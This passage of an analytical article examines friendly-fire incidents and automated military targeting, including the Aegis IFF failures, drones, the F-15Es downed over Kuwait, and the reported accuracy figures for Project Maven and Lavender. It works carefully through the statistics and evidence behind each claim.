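Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account, goes further and describes three people who had correctly identified the jet. It appeared by February 2025, months before the Navy released its report. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it relying on people he did not name.

The first was an operator on the Gettysburg who had received a valid Mode 5 reply. The ship then switched off much of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Eyer doesn't explain how the earlier identification disappeared, but a computer usually attaches an identification to a track. If the ship lost the track, the new one may have started without the identification.

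The second was an operator who recognised the jet by its radar signals but apparently reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. The third was a woman on the carrier who said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to get the message through.

Eyer blames much of this on the Command and Decision software, the part of Aegis that handles IFF data. He says it could delay Mode 5 replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and identifications based on radar signals. If he is right, three apparently independent ways of recognising a friend all depended on one program. He also says that Aegis automatically queries a target before any missile shot and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This is a good safeguard, but it doesn't work if the reply fails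 to arrive.

His account is plausible and fits the later reports of IFF and Link 16 faults, but he also makes the doubtful claim that CEC was down and that the accident could not have happened if it had been working. The investigation described IFF failing to match up with CEC, which suggests that CEC was running at least some of the time and had problems of its own.

### Training or technology?

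U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF, Link 16 or any other equipment.

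The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. The second statement is much more plausible. The full report cited the ship's deficient IFF and Link 16 when it judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to fix faults in Aegis.

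Eyer makes the opposite mistake when he calls the engagement "inevitable" once the software faults had combined. By his own account, several people knew enough to stop it, and the investigation found that people across the strike group had both the information and the time to do so.

The ship fired on the jets only because both the equipment and the crew failed. If IFF and Link 16 had worked, the ship would very probably have displayed the jets as friendly, and nobody would have needed to speak up. The crew would have had a strong reason to check each unknown contact by radio before firing if they had known that IFF was unreliable. But nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, which was a failure of people and procedures as much as of equipment. The official summary is therefore accurate but incomplete. A better-trained crew using the same software would still have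 had to work around the fault.

Hodges left his post in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the public version of the report does not state whether the Navy removed him for the shootdown. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that a senior official told reporters penalties could range from requalifying for a post to action under military law, but declined to publish them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency.

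### Drones without a friendly reply

Drones had already caused identification problems for ships and bases. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, over the Red Sea. Business Insider reports that the missiles did not reach it because of a technical malfunction in the ship's radar system. Germany's defence ministry confirmed at the time that the frigate had fired at a drone that turned out not to be hostile, and said the crew had first asked allied forces whether it was theirs. None had claimed it. Press reports identified the drone as American. No public evidence suggests that software misclassified the drone, and the crew's main problem seems to have been that nobody they asked knew whose it was.

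On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three US soldiers. The attack and the deaths are officially confirmed, but the explanations for the failed defence come from unnamed officials. Soon afterwards, officials told reporters that the defenders might have detected the drone but mistaken it for an American one returning at about the same time, which would be the reverse of a friendly-fire error. Later reports suggested that it had flown too low for the base to detect. Neither account suggests that an automated classifier labelled the drone as friendly.

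Treating every drone without an IFF reply as hostile might help stop an attack like the one on Tower 22, but it would also put friendly Reapers at greater risk.

Drones make identification harder in several ways. First, many are small and reflect little of a radar's signal. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects its signal, so a radar that can detect an airliner at 300 kilometres would detect a drone that reflects one ten-thousandth as much at only about 30.

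Many drones are also slow. Radar software often filters out slow objects to remove birds and road traffic. If engineers relax the filter to catch drones, more birds and vehicles appear on the screen and can cause false alarms.

Low speed gives defenders more time for each individual drone. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, while a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes two. But defenders have less time for each drone when many arrive together. A team with ten minutes has a minute for each of ten drones, but only ten seconds for each of 60. It may also have to watch for missiles and returning jets at the same time, as the Gettysburg's crew did.

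Finally, small friendly drones often carry no IFF transponder, because one adds cost and weight and could fall into enemy hands. A missing reply then doesn't show whose drone it is. If the 20 friendly aircraft in the earlier example were drones without transponders, a contact that didn't reply would have only a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being the missile. The defenders would have to identify friendly drones by agreed routes and schedules, pictures or radio signals. Routes and schedules help only if every force in the area shares them and the operators keep to them.

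### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The statement did not specify which weapon hit the jets, and "air defences" can include fighters and ground-based missile batteries.

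Unnamed sources soon blamed a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* summarised a Wall Street Journal report on a preliminary inquiry, according to which one pilot had fired three missiles. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. Videos that appeared to show one F-15E without its tail fins fit this explanation but do not prove it.

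New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected the losses with the risks of automated weapons. It claimed that the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, but cited no source. Two days earlier, sources had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. The New Lines article gave no evidence that AI had identified the jets or fired at them, and it conceded that the public might never learn whether software, people or both were responsible. Even evidence that a Patriot had fired would not have shown that AI was involved, since the Patriot software in the 2003 accidents followed hand-written rules.

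The article did raise a reasonable question about IFF. Either three transponders failed, or the Kuwaiti side did not query them, did not receive their replies or ignored them. A single Kuwaiti fault seems more likely than three separate American ones, unless the F-15Es were all flying with their transponders off. The former pilot said that a missing reply should in any case lead to a visual check and did not by itself justify shooting.

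Another explanation came from Iran, where state television in June 2026 interviewed three men who said they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet to avoid radar. They claimed the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the Americans. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported their claim and called the story of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 uncorroborated. The men had an interest in taking credit, and they could hardly have known what the Kuwaiti pilot was thinking. But Central Command had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, and a real intruder would make the mistake easier to understand. Kuwaiti forces were already tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

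In September 2026, Valduga reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service list the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This supports the official description of what happened but does not show why it happened. On the present evidence, a human pilot probably fired, and any role for automation, such as a wrong label from a ground radar, remains speculation.

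The evidence is weaker still for an unconfirmed report from October 2026 that a Russian Su-35 fighter destroyed a Russian Mi-8 helicopter in the Voronezh area. There is no known evidence that automation played a part. The helicopter may have been mistaken for an attack drone, since many of those also fly low and slowly, but this is only a guess.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

It is tempting to turn these incidents into a friendly-fire rate, but the published figures give wildly different answers.

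| Calculation | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg's 2 shots at friends, out of those 2 plus the 4 threats the group shot down | 33% | The 4 belong to the whole group and leave out any shots that missed |
| The same 2 shots, compared with more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy | Under 1% | The attempts were against many ships over more than a year, and not all of them led to a shot |
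| 3 F-15Es lost, compared with 200 fighters in the operation by 3 March | 1.5% | Each fighter could fly many times, and other types of aircraft flew too |
| The same 3 losses, compared with 2,000 strikes by 3 March | 0.15% | A strike is not a flight, and many flights may never have passed near a Kuwaiti fighter |

Analysts studying Patriot's use in 2003 at least had the total numbers of engagements and coalition flights. The published accounts of the Red Sea and Kuwait incidents give neither figure, so nobody can work out what share of shots endangered friendly aircraft or how risky it was for friendly pilots to fly nearby.

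The number of errors is also uncertain. If one Kuwaiti pilot misidentified a formation and fired three times, the three losses came from one mistake, and counting them as three independent errors would exaggerate how often pilots make such mistakes. A count of aircraft lost would omit the German frigate's error, because a technical fault saved the drone. It would also omit the error involving the second Super Hornet over the Red Sea, which Central Command left out of its first announcement.

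Misidentifications that people catch before firing are even harder to count. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet, but this did not become public until almost a year later, in the investigation into the loss of the first.

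## Project Maven and the accuracy of image recognition

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. The project's software now helps American forces choose targets around the world. It uses models that learned from labelled pictures, whereas the systems in the earlier accidents, as far as public accounts show, followed rules that programmers had written.

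### How a learned detector finds a vehicle

To train a detector, people draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and label it, for example as a truck or a tank. A training program then runs the model on these images many times, each time comparing its boxes and labels with the human ones and adjusting the model slightly to reduce the difference. The model comes to rely on whatever patterns separated tanks from other things in the training images, which might include the mud around the tanks.

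For each new image, the model produces many possible boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The software discards the boxes that score below a threshold and displays the rest. As with radar, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more vehicles to be missed.

To decide whether a model's box is correct, testers usually divide the area where it overlaps the human's box by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU), and a common rule accepts a box if the ratio is at least 0.5.

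Suppose each pixel of a satellite image covers half a metre, so a truck six metres long and three metres wide fills 12 × 6 = 72 pixels. The model draws a box of the right size, but three pixels too far to the right and three too far down:

overlap = 9 × 3 = 27 pixels

total area covered = 72 + 72 − 27 = 117 pixels

IoU = 27 / 117 ≈ 0.23

The test would record both a false alarm and a missed truck, although the box is only about two metres off. An error that small hardly matters for counting trucks, but it could matter a lot for choosing between two trucks parked side by side.

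A detector also has no obvious false alarm rate. An air-defence crew can count the harmless tracks on its screen, but a photograph of a town doesn't contain a fixed number of things that a model might mistake for a tank. Testers therefore tend to report the detection rate and the precision, and the two can differ widely. Here are two invented detectors, tested on the same images.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
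|---|---|---|
| Real tanks in the images | 100 | 100 |
| Boxes drawn | 80 | 150 |
| Boxes on real tanks | 60 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Tanks missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 60 |

Someone could call either of them "60% accurate".

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon wanted Maven because its drones filmed far more than people could watch. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, described a case in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. CSIS reports that in 2022 an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

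The first Maven models reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. By the end of 2018, Maven was in use at more than 60 sites, though many potential users were still reluctant.

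At first, users displayed Maven's detection boxes in whatever video software they already had. The data company Palantir then built a shared platform, which became the Maven Smart System. It puts detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has risen significantly since.

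Combining sources can make up for a weak detector. Suppose that 60 of every 100 boxes the detector draws contain a real tank, and that a receiver picks up military radio signals near half of the real tanks but near only 5% of the false alarms. It will pick up signals near 30 real tanks and 2 false alarms, so a box with a signal has a 94% chance of being real. As with missile warnings, the sources have to be independent, and a database entry based on an earlier run of the same detector is not independent of that detector.

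The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO bought its own version in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the platform a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have also increased the number of targets the system can process. GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, reports that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added such models and 5,000 a day with them. Manson explains elsewhere that the language models speed up the work that comes after targets are found in images, so the fivefold rise is not evidence that detection has improved. If a tenth of the proposed targets were wrong, people would have to catch 500 errors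 a day instead of 100.

Processing a target differs from striking it. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the American campaign in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a consistent total of over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

It is less clear how many of these strikes relied on Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. But the Reuters article it links to is from 20 March and can't have been the source for that number, since Manson was still giving a total of 7,800 targets a week later. "Supported" could also mean anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map.

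### Where the 60% figure comes from

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. It reported that human analysts were right about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's accuracy falling below 30% in snow or other poor conditions. The analysts were soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been trying out Maven for targeting since 2020, and the task was apparently to recognise a tank.

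These figures are hard to interpret because they come without the number of images, the type of camera, the confidence threshold or the time the soldiers had. It is also unclear whether the soldiers and the software worked on the same pictures, and whether 60% is a detection rate or a precision. The figures don't measure how often a strike hit the wrong thing, because people check the software's detections before anyone attacks.

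Later articles repeat the figures without their original date and task. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, March 2026) repeats the 60% as Defense Department data. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* gives 60% as Maven's "overall targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign", against 84% for experienced analysts, and takes this to mean that two in five targets had errors serious enough to affect the strike. These are almost certainly the old figures, because a new assessment in a different war would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same two numbers. They should not be cited as evidence about Iran.

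Manson's book adds some earlier figures. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article that quotes the book, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect, which would be a precision below 50%. These figures could all be true, since they seem to measure different things in different places.

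Manson also wrote the Bloomberg article, so most of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from one reporter and the people who talked to her. Kraus praises her neutrality but notes that readers may wonder whether the military sometimes gave her a curated view. The several outlets that repeat that Maven is right 60% of the time are not confirming it independently.

These figures are all out of date, because engineers have since retrained the models many times. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but the evidence it gives is about speed and features, not accuracy. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

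### Unfamiliar pictures and misplaced confidence

An experimental Air Force target-recognition program did even worse. Defense One reported in December 2021 that it had been right about 25% of the time while rating its confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, explained that the Air Force had trained the program on data from a sensor viewing a single missile from an oblique angle, then gave it data from a different sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly overhead.

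This is an example of distribution shift. From the side, a missile on a launcher has a long outline and visible wheels, while from above it may look like little more than a narrow rectangle. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test could not separate their effects. Simpson gave the 25% as a rough figure in a talk, not as a published result with a sample size.

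Terrain and weather cause similar problems. Engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Manson says, the models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. Snow can hide a vehicle's outline and tracks, and it makes the background look different from the training video.

The Americans gathered new satellite images and had contractors retrain the models, sometimes overnight. They used pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on its way to Kyiv, and the models began to detect tanks. By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it sent 267. The episode supports both sides of the argument about Maven, because retraining worked quickly but could start only after the models had been used in the new conditions. The models were therefore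 probably at their worst in the first weeks of the war, when there was least time to check them. A model trained on tanks in a column on a road might also do worse on tanks hidden under trees.

The Air Force program's 90% confidence matters as much as its 25% accuracy, because an operator relying on the confidence figure would expect about 10 in every 100 detections to be wrong, when about 75 would have been. Raising the confidence threshold to, say, 80% would not have removed these errors, because detections at 90% confidence would still have passed.

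An image recognition model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score because the score reflects how well the image matches patterns from training. Ordinary training does not teach the model to give low scores to unfamiliar kinds of image. Engineers can correct the scores, a process called recalibration, by checking the model's answers against correctly labelled images from the place where it is being used. In a war they often can't get those labels, since nobody may ever visit a bombed site to find out what the vehicle was.

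Opponents can also deceive detectors. In a civilian experiment in 2019, the Belgian researchers Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé cut the number of people a detector found by nearly three-quarters.

### Tests since 2025

Detectors small enough to run on a drone appear to perform much worse than those that run on large computers. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the attack drones the United States is developing. Engineers adapted Maven's models for these drones using a large collection of images of Chinese ships. In a demonstration in the summer of 2025 for General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson gave no success rate. She attributed the failure partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone, so inaccuracy isn't the only cause.

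Some planners are willing to accept such errors at sea. They told Manson that in a war over Taiwan, commercial ships would have had time to leave, so nearly everything left in a given area would be hostile. This argument about base rates is reasonable if the assumption holds. A detector that can't tell a destroyer from a ferry does little harm where there are no ferries, but one that made similar errors in a city full of civilians would be disastrous.

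The government also buys detections from companies. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which Maxar finds aircraft, ships and vehicles in satellite images for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models. A separate company checks the models. Maxar must deliver results within hours, but the announcement gives no required accuracy.

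A civilian study helps show how much published scores can mislead. The Brighter Side of News' *AI can quickly spot and catalog lunar craters* reports on work by Stuart Robbins and Rachael Hoover, who retested eight automated catalogues of lunar craters, some made with machine learning and some with older methods. They compared these with a large catalogue Robbins had compiled by hand, and counted a crater as found only if its position and size matched the manual entry about as closely as two human experts would match each other. Nearly all the catalogues did worse than their makers had reported, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Some did well on craters of one size and badly on others, which a single overall score had hidden.

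Finding craters is similar to Maven's task in that software has to find small objects in pictures taken from above, although people can hide trucks under nets. The crater results depended heavily on what the testers counted as a match. Robbins and Hoover could also check the scores that the catalogues' makers had published, but outsiders can't do the same for Maven.

### The case for Maven

The strongest argument for Maven is that it can be useful without outperforming a human analyst. Much of the drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched, so even a detector that found only 60% of the vehicles in it would be an improvement.

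A detector that finds fewer tanks than analysts do can still help them find more. Suppose that analysts find 84% of tanks, a detector finds 60%, and the two miss tanks independently. Only 16% × 40% = 6.4% of tanks would be missed by both, so together they would find nearly 94%. The real gain would be smaller, because a well-hidden tank is hard for both to find, and the analysts would have to spend time on the detector's false alarms.

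Maven has found things that people missed. Kraus describes an American raid during which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is impressive evidence about speed and staffing, but it doesn't show how many targets were correct.

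Supporters also argue that better intelligence would save civilians. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven was not used, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Google was an early contractor and left after its employees protested. Another team member argued that an algorithm would have prevented a friendly-fire attack he had witnessed in 2011, because "the machine can't be worse than a human". The 18th Airborne Corps' own comparison shows that a machine can be worse. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar claim from sources about the outdated intelligence behind the Minab strike of 2026.

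These claims are plausible, but they are guesses about what software would have done. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes, more concretely, that a detector watch the area around a target and alert the crew if more people appear, but it does not test a working system. The detector would have to be much better at finding people than the early Maven models were, since a crew might take the absence of an alert to mean that nobody was there.

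A system that finds more objects does not necessarily identify them correctly. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is right, an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle there.

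### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters say that Maven makes strikes more precise. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) tried to check whether civilian harm in Somalia fell after Maven arrived. The Intercept published the article in November 2026 with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It compares the two years up to December 2017, when Maven reached Baledogle air base, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main counts, and the deaths per strike are the second row divided by the first.

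| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the rise in strikes, and about 19 to the rise in deaths per strike.

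Some of those 19 could be due to chance. The fractions in the last row imply roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four. The death toll is even less stable, since one strike on a crowded place can change it considerably.

The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. About nine months of the "before" period fall after the designation, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones either.

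The operators in Somalia disconnected Maven at first, so it probably had no effect on strikes for part of the "after" period, which begins in December 2017.

A longer record suggests that the number of strikes in Somalia depends more on the president than on the software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven spread and improved throughout Biden's four years, yet strikes fell by more than three-quarters from Trump's first term. This doesn't prove that Maven is harmless, because it may make it easier for a president who wants more strikes to carry them out, and strike counts don't measure how many civilians each strike kills.

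The casualty data has problems too. Airwars compiles local reports and, according to The Intercept (2020), rates a claim as "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and the United States confirmed or probably carried out an attack. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that were "fair" or confirmed, but the minimum figures in the new analysis add up to 104 for four years alone. The analysis therefore probably also included weaker claims, unless Airwars has since revised its ratings. US forces had confirmed only five deaths in the whole campaign, which is much less believable than either figure.

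Shabibi's conclusion is more careful than the headline. He accepts that other factors contributed, and argues that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, and Palantir offered no data to the contrary when it replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians". But the figures don't show that Maven caused the deaths either, because they don't show how many people would have died without it.

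A better comparison would use a place where the rules loosened but Maven was not deployed, which is hard to find. The Intercept (2025) reports that civilian casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the rules in his first term, which suggests the rules mattered. But the US military deployed Maven in Iraq and Syria in the same month as in Somalia, and in Afghanistan by 2018. Yemen might be a more useful case if someone could establish when Maven was first used there.

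The best evidence on whether Maven makes strikes safer would be a list of strikes that records whether it helped to find each target. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months. Airwars reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has "no way of knowing" whether a given strike used AI. Yet in 2024 its chief technology officer announced that Maven had helped to find targets for a set of strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed a civilian. So the military can sometimes tell which strikes used Maven, but it apparently doesn't keep the records needed for such a comparison.

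## Lavender and the reported ten per cent error rate

Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, reportedly estimates from phone and surveillance data whether a person belongs to an armed group, whereas Project Maven's models look for objects in pictures. The claim that Lavender was wrong 10% of the time comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call published in April 2024. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of the text. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

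### How the officers described the system

Lavender is a machine-learning program trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics these people shared and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and people who scored above a chosen threshold became potential targets. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people.

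The officers did not list the characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, recommends a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of such characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may do these things simply to survive. This would be a severe case of distribution shift, since frequent moves are a much weaker sign of militancy once bombing has displaced most of the population.

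The officers said the army approved general use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. One of them, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking that the target was a man, since the groups' armed wings have no women. A man Lavender had marked by mistake would pass this check. The army then estimated how many civilians the strike might kill.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each name and finished in 37 days. The army may not have had a hundred analysts to spare, but the short check was partly a choice about how fast to attack.

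Some officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another said that there is no time in war to investigate every junior suspect. They may be right about human judgment, but nobody has published an error rate for analysts doing the same job without Lavender.

### The military's account

| Question | Officers quoted by +972 | Israeli military |
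|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores people | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Who identifies a target? | In practice the program, followed by a brief check | An analyst, after an independent examination and with an officer's approval |
| How many civilians may a strike put at risk? | At times a fixed 15 or 20 for a junior militant | Commanders assess each strike individually |
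| How often is Lavender wrong? | About 10% of the time | No published figure |

In April 2024 the Israeli military told the Guardian that it did not use AI that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave in 2023. In footage obtained by +972, he described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit then set a threshold. He also stressed that humans made the final decisions. He doesn't name Lavender in the quoted passages, but his description shows that the military had a system of this kind.

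Later denials are narrower. IDF (2024), an explanation last updated in October 2026, denies that Lavender selects targets "autonomously" and says that an entry in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. A program that scores people for an analyst to approve would be consistent with both statements. The explanation also mostly describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what people did, so both accounts could be accurate if people ignored the rules.

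### What the 10% measured

The officers said that intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The checkers worked for the army that wanted to use the system. Nobody has published the exact sample size, the threshold at the time, or the evidence the checkers used. If the checkers could see Lavender's scores, automation bias may have made them too ready to agree.

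What counted as an error is also unclear. +972 reports in one place that people in the sample were checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that 10% of the targets were not in its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. Suppose that of 100 marked people, 80 are fighters, 10 are police or civil defence workers and 10 have no link to Hamas. The error rate is 10% if an error means marking someone with no affiliation, and 20% if it means marking someone outside the military wing.

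One source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, more than 10% of the people Lavender marked were not fighters.

If the sample represents the whole list, a 10% error rate means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed wrongly. If the sample had 300 people, for example, the 95% margin of error from chance alone would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Precision would be 90%, but the false alarm rate, the share of non-members who were listed, would be only about 0.16%, because roughly 2.27 million residents were not members.

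These people were not necessarily attacked. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the army extended its home-tracking to everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks into the war. The two accounts imply very different numbers of attacks based on Lavender.

### Why the threshold matters

B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. The list then grew to include more police and civil defence workers. A person could therefore become a target overnight without doing anything new.

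Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so it normally raises the error rate. The table uses invented numbers and an assumed total of 35,000 members of armed groups in Gaza.

| Threshold | People marked | Members | Wrongly marked | Error rate | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 25,500 |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 17,000 |
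| 70 | 37,000 | 27,750 | 9,250 | 25% | 7,250 |

In this example, an army that tested its list at a threshold of 80 would correctly report an error rate of 10%. If it then lowered the threshold to 70 and still assumed 10%, it would expect 3,700 wrong names when the list actually contained 9,250. Something like this may have happened with Lavender, because 37,000 was the peak size of the list and the sample may have come from a shorter one.

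A later figure comes from *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that interviews 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, one interviewee says Lavender had a 15% margin of error and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. A lower threshold would produce a longer list with a higher error rate. But one person can have several phones, and the 15% may come from a different date or version of the system.

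The 10% also doesn't measure how many members Lavender missed, because the checkers sampled only people it had marked. To estimate that, they would have had to investigate a random sample of everyone else. With the invented threshold of 80, a sample of 500 unmarked residents would contain only about four members, so the estimate would be very rough.

### Three errors behind one percentage

The first kind of error is marking the wrong person. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said that most of its mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. The 10% figure was meant to cover such errors, but it may have missed some of them. A checker could correctly conclude that a number belonged to a Hamas member without knowing that his brother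 now carried the phone.

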